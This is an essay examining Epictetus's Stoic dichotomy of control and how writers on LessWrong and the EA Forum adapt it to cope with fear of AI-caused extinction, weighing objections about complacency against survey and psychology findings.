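# The Stoic Dichotomy of Control as Advice for Coping with AI Risk

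## What Epictetus taught about what is up to us

About 1,900 years ago, the Stoic philosopher Epictetus divided things into those that are up to us and those that are not, a division now called the dichotomy of control. Forum writers now recommend it to people who fear AI doom, their shorthand for human extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI. They write on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement concerned with doing the most good. Readers of both sites share estimates of p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI doom. In *Another Way to Be Okay*, Duleba (2023) addressed people with high estimates, who already believe that something terrible may happen in their lifetimes and want to know how to go on living.

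### The opening of the Handbook

Epictetus came from Hierapolis, a Greek city in Asia Minor, and spent part of his life as the slave of an administrator at Nero's court. He gained his freedom and taught in Rome until he had to leave, presumably because of the emperor Domitian's edict against philosophers in 89 CE. He opened a school at Nicopolis in northwestern Greece and lectured there until his death around 135. His student Arrian wrote up the lectures as the *Discourses*. The *Handbook*, or *Enchiridion*, is a short abridgment of them. Many people know only its first lines, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epictetus* warns that the *Handbook* gives a misleading impression of his motivations at some points.

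Living Stoicism's *Some things are what?* (2023) reproduces the classicist A. A. Long's 2018 translation of those lines, which begins: "Some things in the world are up to us, while others are not." Epictetus says that judgement, motivation, desire and aversion, in short whatever is our own doing, are up to us, while our bodies, property, reputations and official positions are not. He says nobody can obstruct what is up to us, but anybody might obstruct the rest, and people who treat the rest as their own end up frustrated and find fault with gods and men.

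In the technical sense used here, desire is a standing belief that something is good, and motivation is the impulse to a particular act. For example, liking apples is a desire, and deciding to eat a particular apple is a motivation. Epictetus assigns all of this to one capacity, *prohairesis*, which scholars translate as "volition" or "faculty of choice".

Epictetus used "whatever is our own doing" to mean much less than everything a person does. In *What Many People Misunderstand about the Stoic Dichotomy of Control*, Tremblay offers a usable test: something is up to you if nothing outside your own character, beliefs and choices could stop it. Playing well in a soccer match fails the test, because flu, a sprained ankle or a car on the way to the game could stop you. Overcoming a bad temper passes, because only your own character stands in the way, even though nobody can switch off a temper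 at will. So "up to us" covers far less than what we can influence, but it includes some things we can't change right away.

Stoics don't deny that people have partial control over many things. Aikin and Stephens (2023), in *Epictetus's Encheiridion*, distinguish things completely up to you, things you have some power to affect, and things not up to you at all. Other people's minds belong in the middle category. Epictetus could try to teach his students, for example, but what they learned was up to them. Aikin and Stephens still hold people responsible only for what is completely up to them, so the middle category leaves the original division intact.

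The mind may not divide so neatly. In a comment under Tremblay's article, the physician Ronald Pies pointed out that cancer pain depends partly on the patient's character and partly on how far the disease has spread and how well the drugs work. Tremblay answered that the sensation is not up to the patient, but the judgement that it is a harm is. Another commenter, Greg Lopez, acknowledged that this reply assumes a small core of the mind that is free to agree or disagree with whatever the rest of the mind presents. If there is no such core, Epictetus's division fails.

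### Is "control" a fair translation?

Translators disagree on how to translate Epictetus's Greek phrase *eph' hemin*. Elizabeth Carter (1758) wrote "in our power", W. A. Oldfather (1928) wrote "under our control", and Robert Dobbin (2008) translated it in terms of what we are responsible for. Long and Robin Waterfield (2022) chose "up to us". People often credit Carter with the popular wording that starts "Things in our control are opinion, pursuit, desire, aversion", but its translator is unknown, according to Living Stoicism's *What is Controlling What?* (2023).

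That essay dismisses the whole dichotomy of control as a naïve misinterpretation. Living Stoicism's longer treatment takes the phrase to mean what is ours, which is the working of our own minds. Tremblay objects to "control" on different grounds. If the word means the ability to decide, it overstates our power. No Stoic thought an addict could simply decide to stop being one, and readers who expect that kind of power conclude that they are failing at Stoicism. If it means strong influence, it also covers the soccer match. He prefers to speak of what depends on us, or what we cause.

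Translating Epictetus's phrase as "control" is also defensible. The Dickinson College Commentaries' *What Is and Is Not in Our Control* keeps the word and sensibly explains it as our internal disposition. Sadler's *Unpacking the "dichotomy of control"* criticizes the slogan but points out that Cicero and Seneca drew the same distinction with the Latin *in nostra potestate*, "in our power". Tremblay's own account of the grammar also allows that sense, since the preposition *epi* with this form of the pronoun can mean either "depend upon" or "be in the power of". The ownership reading rests mainly on the sentences that follow, where Epictetus talks about what is and isn't our own. "Control" is therefore a tolerable translation, but it makes a poor slogan because English speakers who hear it will wrongly count writing a good report or keeping a job among the things that are up to us.

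### Why the division brings calm

Epictetus thought that fear and grief rest on judgements, which is a much stronger claim than the common defence of the dichotomy, that worry about what you can't change is wasted effort. On his view, to fear death is to judge that death is bad. In *Enchiridion* 5 he argues that death itself can't be what frightens people, or it would have frightened Socrates. Instead, their judgement about death frightens them, and judgement is up to us.

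The argument also depends on the Stoic theory of value, which holds that only virtue, the right condition of one's volition, is good and only vice is bad. Everything that is not up to us, including our own death, is "indifferent", meaning that it cannot by itself make a life go well or badly. Someone who dreads losing an indifferent thing has therefore misjudged its worth. Epictetus says the dread will go away once the person corrects this mistake.

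*Enchiridion* 2 explains how disappointment arises. Desire aims at getting something and aversion at avoiding something, so anyone who directs either at things that other people or bad luck can obstruct will eventually be disappointed. Someone who directs them only at their own choices cannot be thwarted.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Epictetus told students not to be "unfeeling like a statue", and he allowed that even the wisest person may turn pale at sudden danger, provided they don't agree that something bad is happening. His teaching was still demanding. He said we should love our children the way one is fond of a crystal goblet, remembering all along that it can break. His reason for calm was that even a child's death would not be an evil, so a parent who can't believe this would need a different reason to be calm.

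### Why a Stoic still acts

The Stoics classed life and health as indifferent, but this leaves open why anyone should step out of the way of a cart. The early Stoic Aristo held that, apart from virtue and vice, nothing was worth preferring to anything else. In Cicero's dialogue *De Finibus* (*On Ends*; Loeb edition, 1931), Cato speaks for the Stoics and replies that this would throw the whole of life into confusion and leave wisdom without a function. Zeno of Citium, who founded the school, had therefore ranked the indifferents. Health, sound senses and wealth are preferred, while pain, disease and poverty are rejected. Zeno's word for "preferred" also meant "promoted", and he took it from the royal court, where it described the officials just below the king but never the king himself. A preferred indifferent likewise ranks below virtue. It is worth pursuing, but losing it does not make a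 person's life bad.

Epictetus taught that it matters how we treat indifferent things. He gave the example of a ball game (*Discourses* 2.5), in which the players know that the ball is worth nothing but still run as hard as they can to catch it, because they care about playing properly. He also thought that a parent who stays at the bedside of a desperately sick child behaves more naturally than one who runs away to weep. Sadler uses these passages to answer readers who conclude from the *Handbook* that nothing external matters.

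In *On Ends* 3.22, Cato illustrates the idea with a man who does everything he can to aim a spear or an arrow straight at a mark. Doing all he can is his ultimate end. Hitting the mark is, in Cato's terms, "to be chosen" but not "to be desired", because only good things are to be desired, while things that are merely preferred can still be chosen. A gust of wind can blow the arrow off course after it leaves the bow, but by then the archer has already achieved his end or failed at it.

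Ancient critics found this baffling. Vogt's *Taking the Same Things Seriously and Not Seriously* opens with one who complained that an archer who does everything in his power just for the sake of doing so, and not to hit the target, would be talking in riddles. The complaint grew into a dilemma. Either hitting the target matters in its own right, and the Stoics have a second ultimate good that they don't acknowledge, or it doesn't, and the archer has no reason to aim at the target rather than at something else. The best Stoic answer is that the target determines what counts as shooting well, but hitting it isn't what makes the archer's life good. That seems right, but it is less obvious that people can care about a target enough to aim well and then feel no distress when they miss. Forum readers who want to work hard on AI risk without despair need to do both.

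In *Discourses* 2.6, Epictetus quotes a rule from Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, about how long to keep pursuing things that are not up to us. In the translation on Sacred Texts, Chrysippus holds fast to whatever is better suited to securing natural things, such as health, "as long as the consequences are unknown to me", since God made him able to choose them. If he really knew that illness was ordained for him now, he would wish to be ill, just as a foot, if it had a mind, would wish to get muddy. Although a foot considered alone is better clean, it belongs to a walker who has to go through puddles.

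Under this rule, people should accept an outcome only once they know it will happen. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% does not know the outcome and should keep choosing survival, which is relevant to the charge that the Stoics are complacent. The comparison to a muddy foot is harder to apply. Epictetus believed that a benevolent Zeus runs the universe, so the foot belongs to a walker and the mud serves a purpose. A reader without that belief can adopt the first half of the rule, and keep choosing survival while the outcome is unknown, but has no obvious ground for *wishing* for the mud.

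### How the popular versions differ

The everyday version of Epictetus's two-part division counts actions, not just decisions, as within our control. In *The Trichotomy of Control*, Ali Abdaal recalls telling viewers of his advice videos that we control only our thoughts and actions, and shouldn't concern ourselves with anything else. For Epictetus, the decision to act is up to us, but carrying it out requires a body and some luck. Epictetus also told people to handle external things with care, which is different from not concerning oneself with them.

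The Serenity Prayer is much younger than people tend to think. It asks God for serenity to accept what we cannot change, courage to change what we can, and wisdom to tell the two apart. In October 1932 Winnifred Wygal, an official of the American YWCA, copied an early version into her diary and credited it to her colleague, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. She published a prayer based on it the next March, and researchers still disagree about which of them deserves the credit. A member of Alcoholics Anonymous saw it in a newspaper death notice in 1941, and the organisation made it famous. The prayer's resemblance to Epictetus's teaching doesn't prove that it came from him, since the Buddhist scholar Shantideva made a similar point in eighth-century India.

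The Serenity Prayer divides the world into what can and cannot be changed. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the world works and what one's efforts would achieve, which is why the person praying asks for wisdom. Epictetus would class a law or a marriage as "not up to us" however good the chances of improving it, so his division doesn't require a forecast. The prayer also leaves people's values as they were. A widow can accept her husband's death with serenity and still think it a terrible thing, whereas Epictetus expected serenity to come from giving up that judgement.

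The Mother Goose rhyme "For every ailment under the sun", which Duleba quotes in place of the prayer, dates from 1827 at the latest. In the rhyme, a person should try to find a remedy if there is one and "never mind it" if there is none. The test is whether a remedy exists, no matter who might find it. Taken literally, this rule is demanding, because people seldom learn for certain that no remedy exists.

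William Irvine's *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009) did much to shape the modern version of the dichotomy. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Irvine divides things into those we fully control, those we can't affect at all, such as the sunrise, and those we partly control, such as winning at tennis. For the last group he recommends an internal goal, such as competing as hard as you can rather than winning. The Christian Century reports a workplace version, in which the aim is to work as hard as possible rather than to gain the boss's approval. Duncan Sabien gives LessWrong readers similar advice about their "victory condition", the result they must reach to feel they have succeeded.

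Irvine departs from Epictetus over what has value. He makes tranquillity the aim of Stoic ethics, where the Stoics had put virtue, and the reviewer notes that he never mentions indifferent things. He doesn't depart from Epictetus by adding a middle class between what is up to us and what isn't, since Aikin and Stephens have one too and his tennis player looks a lot like Cato's archer. But the player's internal goal is meant to protect his peace of mind, while the archer's aim stands for the good itself. Even competing as hard as you can isn't strictly up to you, because a torn muscle can force you to stop.

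### A vote on a bill

Suppose an AI policy worker has spent a year on a bill that would require safety tests for advanced models, and the legislature votes on Thursday. Epictetus would say that the vote is not up to her, and neither is whether her briefing reaches the right person, whether she keeps her job, or whether she is well enough to make phone calls on Wednesday. Her judgement of the bill, her decision to keep arguing for it honestly, and her view of what defeat would mean are up to her. The bill's passage is what Stoics call a preferred indifferent, something worth pursuing but not a true good, so she works for it until the vote. If the bill fails, she has lost nothing good, and any distress she feels comes from misjudging what its passage was worth.

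Irvine would treat the vote like the tennis match. She can affect the outcome but can't guarantee it, so she replaces the goal of passing the bill with the goal of making the best case she can, and on Thursday night she judges herself by whether she did. She can still think that defeat is bad for the world.

Under the popular rule, she asks whether she can change the result, and her answer depends on how she counts the votes. If two members are undecided, she should be making calls. If she thinks on Monday that the bill is ten votes short, she accepts the result and goes home. Chrysippus would still be making calls on Wednesday, because he wouldn't know the result yet.

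## The case for the advice, as forum writers make it

In the summer of 2023 a content writer posted *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* on the EA Forum. She had first worried that ChatGPT would take her job, and now she spent every free moment looking up other people's estimates of p(doom). She wrote that this was like hearing from about 30 doctors who disagreed. She felt paralysed because she didn't think anyone with her school maths would solve alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people want. She asked how others coped.

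About a dozen people answered. Some thought the danger was smaller than she feared, one told her that AI safety needed people with her skills, and another quoted C. S. Lewis on living under the threat of nuclear war. A reply of 8 August recommended "mindfulness and/or stoicism", breaks from the internet, and planning for a career, a family and retirement. Planning can be calming, and it will have been the right choice if the feared AI disaster never happens, just as the 1990s fear of "grey goo", or runaway nanomachines, never came true.

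### How often anyone mentions the Stoics

Journalists and LessWrong readers have asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the writers who expect AI to kill everyone, how he copes. He answered in December 2025 in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, though he doubted that his answer would help. A commenter added that anxious readers could "take a page from Stoicism" by imagining all the ways things could go wrong, trying to make peace with whatever lies outside their control, and using the tools they have to steer towards something better.

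That comment combines the dichotomy of control with another Stoic exercise, *premeditatio malorum*, the deliberate imagining of misfortunes. Another EA Forum writer doubts that this exercise still works when the misfortune is extinction. A Roman who pictured the ruin of his city could tell himself that humanity would carry on without him, but someone who pictures AI doom has no such comfort and may just become more anxious. The doubt seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the advice about control.

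Two EA Forum posts rely on Epictetus at greater length. One is a letter to a friend upset by the news, which discusses climate change, war and poverty but doesn't mention AI. Its writer argues that our own efforts are all we control and all that anyone should judge us by, so doctors shouldn't blame themselves when a patient dies despite their best efforts. The writer adds that nobody should try to turn the moon into cheese to feed the world, and that a person who sees no possibility of success should perhaps switch to another cause. This limit requires people to estimate their chance of success, which Epictetus's own division between what we control and what we don't does not require.

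In the other post, which is about AI, the writer argues that no single company, government or researcher decides where AI development leads, so responsibility is spread among everyone involved but doesn't disappear. The example is a safety researcher in a lab who must decide whether to raise concerns about publishing a newly discovered jailbreaking technique (a way to make a model ignore its safety rules), because publication might help attackers more than defenders. In the writer's view, the researcher may not have the final word, but that is no excuse for keeping quiet, because the researcher still controls whether to speak up and what to argue for. The writer concedes that Stoicism can't replace stronger institutions or technical safeguards.

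LessWrong has a tag for the subject, *Stoicism / Letting Go / Making Peace*, which the user Raemon last edited in August 2020. In a note on the tag, Raemon defines the idea as making peace with reality, calls it related to grieving, and wonders whether the tagged posts belong together. The tag has thirteen posts, on subjects including forgiveness, patience and nerve blisters, and only three have "Stoic" or "Stoicism" in the title.

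Searching the forums for "Stoicism" makes it look more popular than it is. Open threads give a better idea. In a later LessWrong thread, someone who had begun to feel that AI might kill them within five years asked for tips on "not going insane". Only one of the about two dozen direct replies to that thread and the 2023 appeal named Stoicism.

Forum writers far more often give this kind of advice without calling it Stoic. In *Dying with Whimsy*, a LessWrong writer who takes seriously the idea of having about two years left resolves to take whatever actions might help and to stop caring about dying. A commenter on *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* tells readers to work on the problem and not to worry about it the rest of the time, since how long we last is "ultimately outside of our control". Strad, a recent graduate who works in tech, advises EA Forum readers to accept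 that nothing lasts, stay in the present and keep trying to create safe AI. Strad also recommends meditation, and acceptance of impermanence is at least as much a Buddhist theme as a Stoic one. Writers who give this advice have often come to it through something other than Epictetus.

### Duleba's two buckets

Gretta Duleba's *Another Way to Be Okay* is the fullest version of the advice that doesn't mention the Stoics. She published it on 19 February 2023, when her job was helping people with relationship and sex problems. She later turned it into a speech for Secular Solstice, a non-religious winter celebration. By then she worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which she calls "one of the doomiest places around" in *For every ailment under the sun*.

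She begins by sorting problems into two buckets, those a person can control and those they can't. The first calls for agency and the second for acceptance. In the speech she admits that sorting them correctly is "pretty hard". She puts AI doom mostly in the second bucket, even for a leading AI researcher, because nobody will save everyone alone. She says people hate that bucket and try to escape it by clinging to control, which makes them anxious, or by getting angry, or by sinking into depression.

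Duleba takes acceptance to mean seeing clearly how limited your own role is and then grieving on purpose. *Another Way to Be Okay* describes how she does this. She pictures in detail the future she used to expect and what she loved about it, and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Then she pictures the future she now expects, which holds mostly losses but also a few things that might be a relief. Rage, fear and despair build up, and at their peak she wonders whether she can bear them, though so far she always has. Afterwards she drinks some water, rests and gets on with her day. She repeats the practice because a big loss takes more than one sitting to grieve.

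She argues next that even people with no power over the main problem have power over something, and that it's "too soon just to give up on everything" because nobody knows how much time is left. She recommends that people set achievable goals that stretch them a little, and that they improve their own corner of the world. They will have been glad of what they built whether or not humanity survives.

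Finally, she gives her readers permission to work on something else. She answers "Maybe!" to the question of whether people who worry about a problem should work on it themselves, but says other work counts too. She also suggests mixing work and play evenly from now on instead of saving the rewards for a retirement that may never come.

That permission is the part most likely to alarm anyone who wants more people working on AI risk. One person's career proves little, but Duleba took on a larger role after accepting how small hers was. In early 2023 she wrote that her work did no good on AI risk, and by the time of the speech she had joined an institute devoted to it.

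Epictetus divided acts of the mind from everything else. Duleba instead divides problems into those a person can control and those they can't, which is the weak point of the advice because many problems fit neither category. A person who could lower the risk of extinction very slightly doesn't control it, but isn't powerless over it either. Duleba acknowledges this with the word "mostly" but doesn't say what that person should do.

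### Sabien's argument

Duncan Sabien published a companion essay on the same day. He and Duleba wrote in parallel and helped each other. Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) reads as a personal account, but there is an argument in it:

1. You lose nothing, and fail at nothing, by not taking a step that was never possible.
2. If your victory condition depends on something you don't control, then whether you're okay depends on luck or on other people.
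3. You can choose where to put your victory condition.
4. Doing the best you can with what you have is under your control.
5. So if you define victory as having done your best, even the end of the world can't take it from you.

Sabien calls the impossible steps in the first premise "fabricated options". He says some people torment themselves for not having given more when they were already at their limit. He adds that others did have more to give and chose not to, so it is still possible to fail.

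The next two premises come from advice Sabien gives to middle-school children. A child who can't feel settled until her parents admit they were unfair has made her peace of mind depend on them, and they may simply be stubborn. Many children have never realised that they can choose a different condition for feeling settled, and when Sabien tells them so, they usually choose one.

He also draws on a psychological model that he finds persuasive but admits is obscure. In this model, people feel okay only while they have a plan they expect to work. If they lose the plan, they get depressed, search frantically for a new one, or deceive themselves. A plan that requires being alive in thirty years is now shaky for anyone with a high p(doom), but a plan to "do my best throughout" can still succeed.

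The fourth premise needs the most care. An injury can stop Irvine's tennis player from meeting the goal. Sabien's wording avoids this problem because "best" means best in the circumstances, so an injury lowers the standard along with the performance. However, you can seldom be sure what your best was, which always leaves room for a conscientious person to suspect that there was one more email to send and for a lazy one to decide that there wasn't.

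Sabien's conclusion is modest. He still calls the end of the species a huge and traumatic tragedy, and claims only that it "can't quite cut at the core of you". He is protecting people's opinion of themselves, and doesn't promise that they'll be happy. He also offers the consolation that good years count even if nothing comes of them, as with the nearly two decades when girls in Afghanistan went to school before the Taliban returned.

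He warns that many people "need the opposite lesson" because they already blame everything on outside forces. They need to discover how much they can choose. His essay is for people who think they had more control than they did. The woman who wrote the 2023 appeal doesn't fit neatly into either group. She couldn't stop reading about the danger and was also sure she had nothing to offer. If she had read only the half about acceptance, she might have concluded that she was right about having nothing to offer.

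### How far this is from Epictetus

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a community list of resources updated in April 2023, calls Sabien's idea "Stoic-flavored". That description is about right, since Sabien himself calls it "a sort of Stoic mentality" and his victory condition is close to that of Cato's archer. Duleba's remark that the future she lost "was never really mine anyway" also resembles Epictetus's warning against treating external things as our own.

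Neither Sabien nor Duleba accepts the Stoic theory of value. To Epictetus, human survival would be only a preferred indifferent. Sabien says he "really really" wants to live and that a world in which humanity survives is a better one. Duleba, who has three children, can "barely breathe" when she thinks that their lives might be cut short. Epictetus would try to correct the judgement behind that pain, but she lets herself feel it and finds that it peaks and then recedes.

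A commenter on *Another Way to Be Okay* comes closer to original Stoicism. This person thinks acceptance doesn't have to involve grief, and that people bring grief on themselves by not accepting things fully enough: "You say all's well and you move on." The commenter would still try to stop the disaster if given the chance, and admits that reaching this kind of acceptance takes a lot of effort in advance.

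Duleba and Sabien ask less of their readers than Epictetus did. A parent who could never believe that her child's death is not an evil can still grieve for an hour and then make dinner, or judge her year by what she tried to do. In return, they promise less than Epictetus, who offered freedom from distress. They promise only that distress won't take over your life, which is easier for most people frightened by AI to believe.

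### The combined case

Together, these writers give three reasons to take the advice: panic makes people worse at the work, no single person can fix the problem, and people can keep going only if their self-worth doesn't depend on the result.

One of Sabien's reasons for not staking himself on survival is that panic does harm. He expects that staking himself on it would make him erratic, unstrategic and possibly too depressed to help. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, the LessWrong writer Ruby (2025) describes the same harm from his own experience. When a feeling seems unbearable, the urge to escape it can push him to act, but the desperation makes him less effective.

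An EA Forum post in August 2026 discussed a survey of 80 people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. In the survey, 52% said psychological difficulties had at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who are struggling may have been more likely to respond, and the survey didn't test Stoic advice. But 68% had trouble switching off from work, while only 22% reported a fear of death. If that is typical, the thought "I've done what I can today" may help people in these fields more than any argument about mortality.

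The safest of the three reasons is that no one can fix the problem alone. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an EA Forum writer calls it "delusional" to work on AI risk believing that there must be some way to solve it single-handedly. The writer links that belief to heroic responsibility, the idea from Yudkowsky's fiction that you stay responsible for the outcome even after doing your assigned part. It follows that nobody should judge themselves by whether humanity survives, though one person's share of the work may still make a difference. The policy worker waiting for Thursday's vote can't make AI safe by herself, but she may well change the minds of two undecided members.

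The claim about self-worth is harder to establish. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, an EA Forum post of December 2025, supports part of it. Its author thinks that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork, and knows many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. The post's remedy most like Sabien's is to choose work whose process you enjoy, so that you still have a reason to do it when the outlook is bleak. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in a partly joking post in April 2022. Scammell and DivineMango quote him as saying that people should set their hearts on dying with dignity, "something you can actually obtain", rather than on survival.

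"Only" is too strong, because anger motivates some people. A father commenting on another EA Forum post about finding peace wrote that righteous fury at those who impose such risks makes him more motivated and keeps him from despairing alone. Others like the problem because it is so hard. The advice is for people who lose motivation when their p(doom) rises. If they judge themselves by the outcome, they'll be least able to help when they think the danger is greatest. Judging themselves by their effort gives them the same reason to work whether their p(doom) is 10% or 90%.

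## Does acceptance make people give up too early?

Judging yourself by your effort only helps if you keep making the effort. Critics of the advice expect many people to stop, because people who can feel calm about anything they don't control have a motive to decide that they control very little.

### Calling a hard problem impossible

One LessWrong writer loved Stoicism for about five months in 2021 and later explained why the enthusiasm wore off. The writer still likes some of the exercises, such as imagining losses and remembering death, but distrusts sorting things by whether we control them, since strictly speaking only the past is out of our control. Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about how often people wrongly call things impossible. The writer thinks calling something "outside my control" is an even bigger retreat than calling it "impossible", because it admits that somebody else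 might manage it.

The objection rests on incentives. Deciding that you can't solve a problem is easier than solving it. If that decision also makes you indifferent, you lose the distress that would have made you try again. So you will tend to write off problems you could have done something about.

Giving up too early does less harm when the person who gives up is also the one who suffers. Someone who gives up too soon on curing their own fatigue will still wake up tired, and will probably try again. But someone who decides that a starving child in Africa is beyond their help can forget about the child, and nothing in their own day will prompt them to reconsider. The writer thinks the danger is even greater with abstract threats to the future. AI doom is an odd case because the reader is a potential victim but feels no hunger or tiredness from it today. A mildly worried person with a busy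 job might forget about it, though the woman who wrote the 2023 appeal was in no danger of doing so.

Epictetus has a good answer to part of this objection, because he never treated "not up to us" as a reason to stop. Likewise, Cato's archer shoots at a target he doesn't control, and Chrysippus keeps choosing survival until he knows the outcome. The objection is much stronger against the popular rule that people should accept what they can't change, and against Duleba's two buckets, although she tells her readers to keep striving.

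The point about lost distress is harder to answer. Epictetus would say that wanting to play the game properly is enough motive, and that may have been true for him. Duleba and Sabien have a better reply for the rest of us, because they don't try to produce indifference. A mother who will grieve for her children's future either way gains little comfort from declaring the problem hopeless. The LessWrong critic reaches a similar view: "You should care, I think, but not fall into turmoil."

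### Lewis and the atomic bomb

Commenters often send frightened readers to C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living with the atomic bomb. He says we should live as we would have lived in the sixteenth century, when plague came to London almost every year. If the bomb is coming, we should be working, teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis when it arrives, not huddled together "like frightened sheep".

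In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby finds some of Lewis's paragraphs really good and others really awful. He mainly objects to what he calls "non-agency", meaning that Lewis writes as if nothing his readers do affects whether the bomb comes. Ruby leaves open whether that was true of the bomb but denies that it is true of AI, since even ordinary people in Western democracies can lobby governments, companies and their neighbours. He wants people to think about AI quite a lot of the time, though not at every moment.

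Ruby also rejects Lewis's consolation that we were all going to die anyway. He thinks every year of life is precious and that even death from old age may not be necessary. Lewis adds that the whole universe will end in "NOTHING", so he can't get excited about its ending early, and Ruby comments only "Wtf." This is a little unfair, because Lewis was a Christian describing what follows if there is no God.

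The charge of non-agency is fair when someone quotes Lewis's famous paragraph alone. But the paragraph is about how to spend one's days under a threat, and it doesn't rule out action such as writing to a legislator. The person who quoted Lewis in reply to *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* evidently saw no conflict between Lewis's advice and taking action. They worked on a job board that lists AI safety roles, and their reply also said that working on the problems that worry you is empowering and that AI safety labs sometimes hire content writers.

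Ruby's own experience is a better guide than the plague. When his wife had cancer, he couldn't control the disease, but he still did many things because, if she died, he didn't want to look back and think of something that might have helped. Five years later, she is fine.

### Counting one person at a time

The advice is to consider what you can control yourself, but AI policy depends on many people acting together, and a group can sometimes solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone.

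Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 20% and 10,000 people each cut it by 0.0001 percentage points, for a total of one percentage point. Each of them can truthfully say that she alone only lowered the risk to 19.9999%. But 0.0001 percentage points is one chance in a million, and in a population of 8 billion, cutting the risk by that much saves an expected 8,000 lives. If all 10,000 decide that the problem is out of their control and stop working on it, the expected loss is 80 million lives.

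This example assumes that the shares add up, but often they don't, because a bill either passes or fails. Suppose instead that a bill would cut the risk by one point, and that each of 10,000 campaigners has one chance in 10,000 of deciding whether it passes. Each campaigner's expected share is still 0.0001 points, even though nearly all of them will have changed nothing. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure a share this small, and a clumsy campaigner's share may be negative. Even so, people should ask whether their part, added to everyone else's, is worth the trouble, rather than whether they can control the outcome.

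Heroic responsibility has the opposite problem. In Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry tells Hermione that whatever happens is always your fault and that having tried your best is no excuse, whereas Sabien counts having done your best as the victory. Under Harry's rule, a safety researcher who reports a flaw and hears nothing back would have to keep asking, which prevents one common kind of complacency. But a person who feels responsible for the entire outcome will find it hard to settle for doing a dull one-ten-thousandth of the work.

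The EA Forum writer who called it delusional to hope to fix AI risk single-handedly has seen volunteers at PauseAI US, a group that organises protests, get frustrated because protests take a lot of cooperation and start small. These volunteers prefer to imagine that one tweet or video will go viral, and they accuse the writer of not being serious because the group's strategy takes three to six years. Others seem to tell themselves that they only have to keep going for three years, by which time they will have either won or died. Some are so burnt out that they begin to see an upside to dying. The writer wants people to prepare for a long effort and enjoy what is good in life meanwhile.

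A commenter asked whether this meant giving up on the scenarios where dangerous AI arrives soonest. The writer doubted that the panicking volunteers were really working on those scenarios, and said that if nothing could work within three years, people should do things that take longer. That reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on the judgement that nothing could work that soon, and the former Stoic on LessWrong thinks people make that sort of judgement too quickly.

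Feeling too responsible can also make people quit. In *Climate Activism and Coping With Eco-Emotions*, participants said that the protest group Extinction Rebellion encouraged members to balance action with self-care. Former activists said that strong guilt and a sense of responsibility had upset that balance, until they were exhausted and stayed away for a long time.

The woman who wrote the 2023 appeal had asked what she could do alone and concluded that she could not help. One commenter, a former teacher who now worked on research management and case studies for AI standards, agreed that the problem is hard and that the people working on it are often impressive, but denied that anyone's background is irrelevant or that it is too late to learn. The commenter said AI safety also needs historians, activists, journalists, content editors, office managers and finance specialists, and offered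 to take bets on finding a suitable position for anyone who still felt useless.

Twice in 2026, people acted together on AI when none of them could have decided the result alone. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in its December article *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed him. The letter may have made this easier, but the order of events doesn't prove it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December, and none was law.

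The other case is the local votes on data centres on 3 November. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, in Political Wire, cited CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes had a more concrete result than the letter because the measures restrict construction. But opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution rather than extinction, and a company that can't build in one town can look for another. Neither case shows that the risk from AI has fallen.

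### Do calmer people do less?

The complacency objection also makes a factual claim, that people who calm down do less. Psychologists have tested this on politics and climate change.

In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018) studied reappraisal, which means changing how you think about an event so that it upsets you less, in six samples totalling 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. In all six samples, people who reappraised more reported or planned less political action, such as protesting, donating or volunteering. The average standardised association was −0.21, so reappraisal accounted for about 4% of the differences in action. When the researchers followed up 145 people from one sample about two months later, the link between reappraisal and the action people had actually taken was weaker (−0.09) and not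 statistically significant in the main analysis.

A correlation like this could arise because calm reduces action, or because less committed people find it easier to be calm. To separate these explanations, the team ran experiments on two of the samples, 600 people in all. Everyone watched a two-minute clip about Donald Trump's first 100 days in office. The team told half of them to reappraise, for example by thinking that in 20 years all this "will be a blip", and told the others to let themselves feel whatever they felt.

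The reappraisers felt less negative emotion afterwards, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. But they didn't plan less action. They planned slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.03 in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Ford and colleagues still see a downside, because the instructions lowered negative emotion and people with less negative emotion planned less action (small indirect effects of −0.09 and −0.06). They suggest that something else, such as resistance to being told how to feel, pushed action back up. That is possible, but they didn't measure it. The simpler reading is that the instructions calmed people down without changing how much action they planned.

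The same researchers then studied everyday life in *The Political Is Personal* (Feinberg and Ford, 2020), in which 198 Americans kept diaries for two weeks and another 811 did so for three weeks. Political events upset people, and on average those feelings were associated with worse well-being and more motivation to act. The supplement to the published version shows that the trade-off was small. In the larger study, on days when people reappraised one point more successfully than usual, their motivation to act was 0.02 points lower on a scale from 0 to 6. For distraction, the drop was 0.03 points. Average motivation was only about 0.5, however, so it had little room to fall. The journal published a correction to the article in September 2023.

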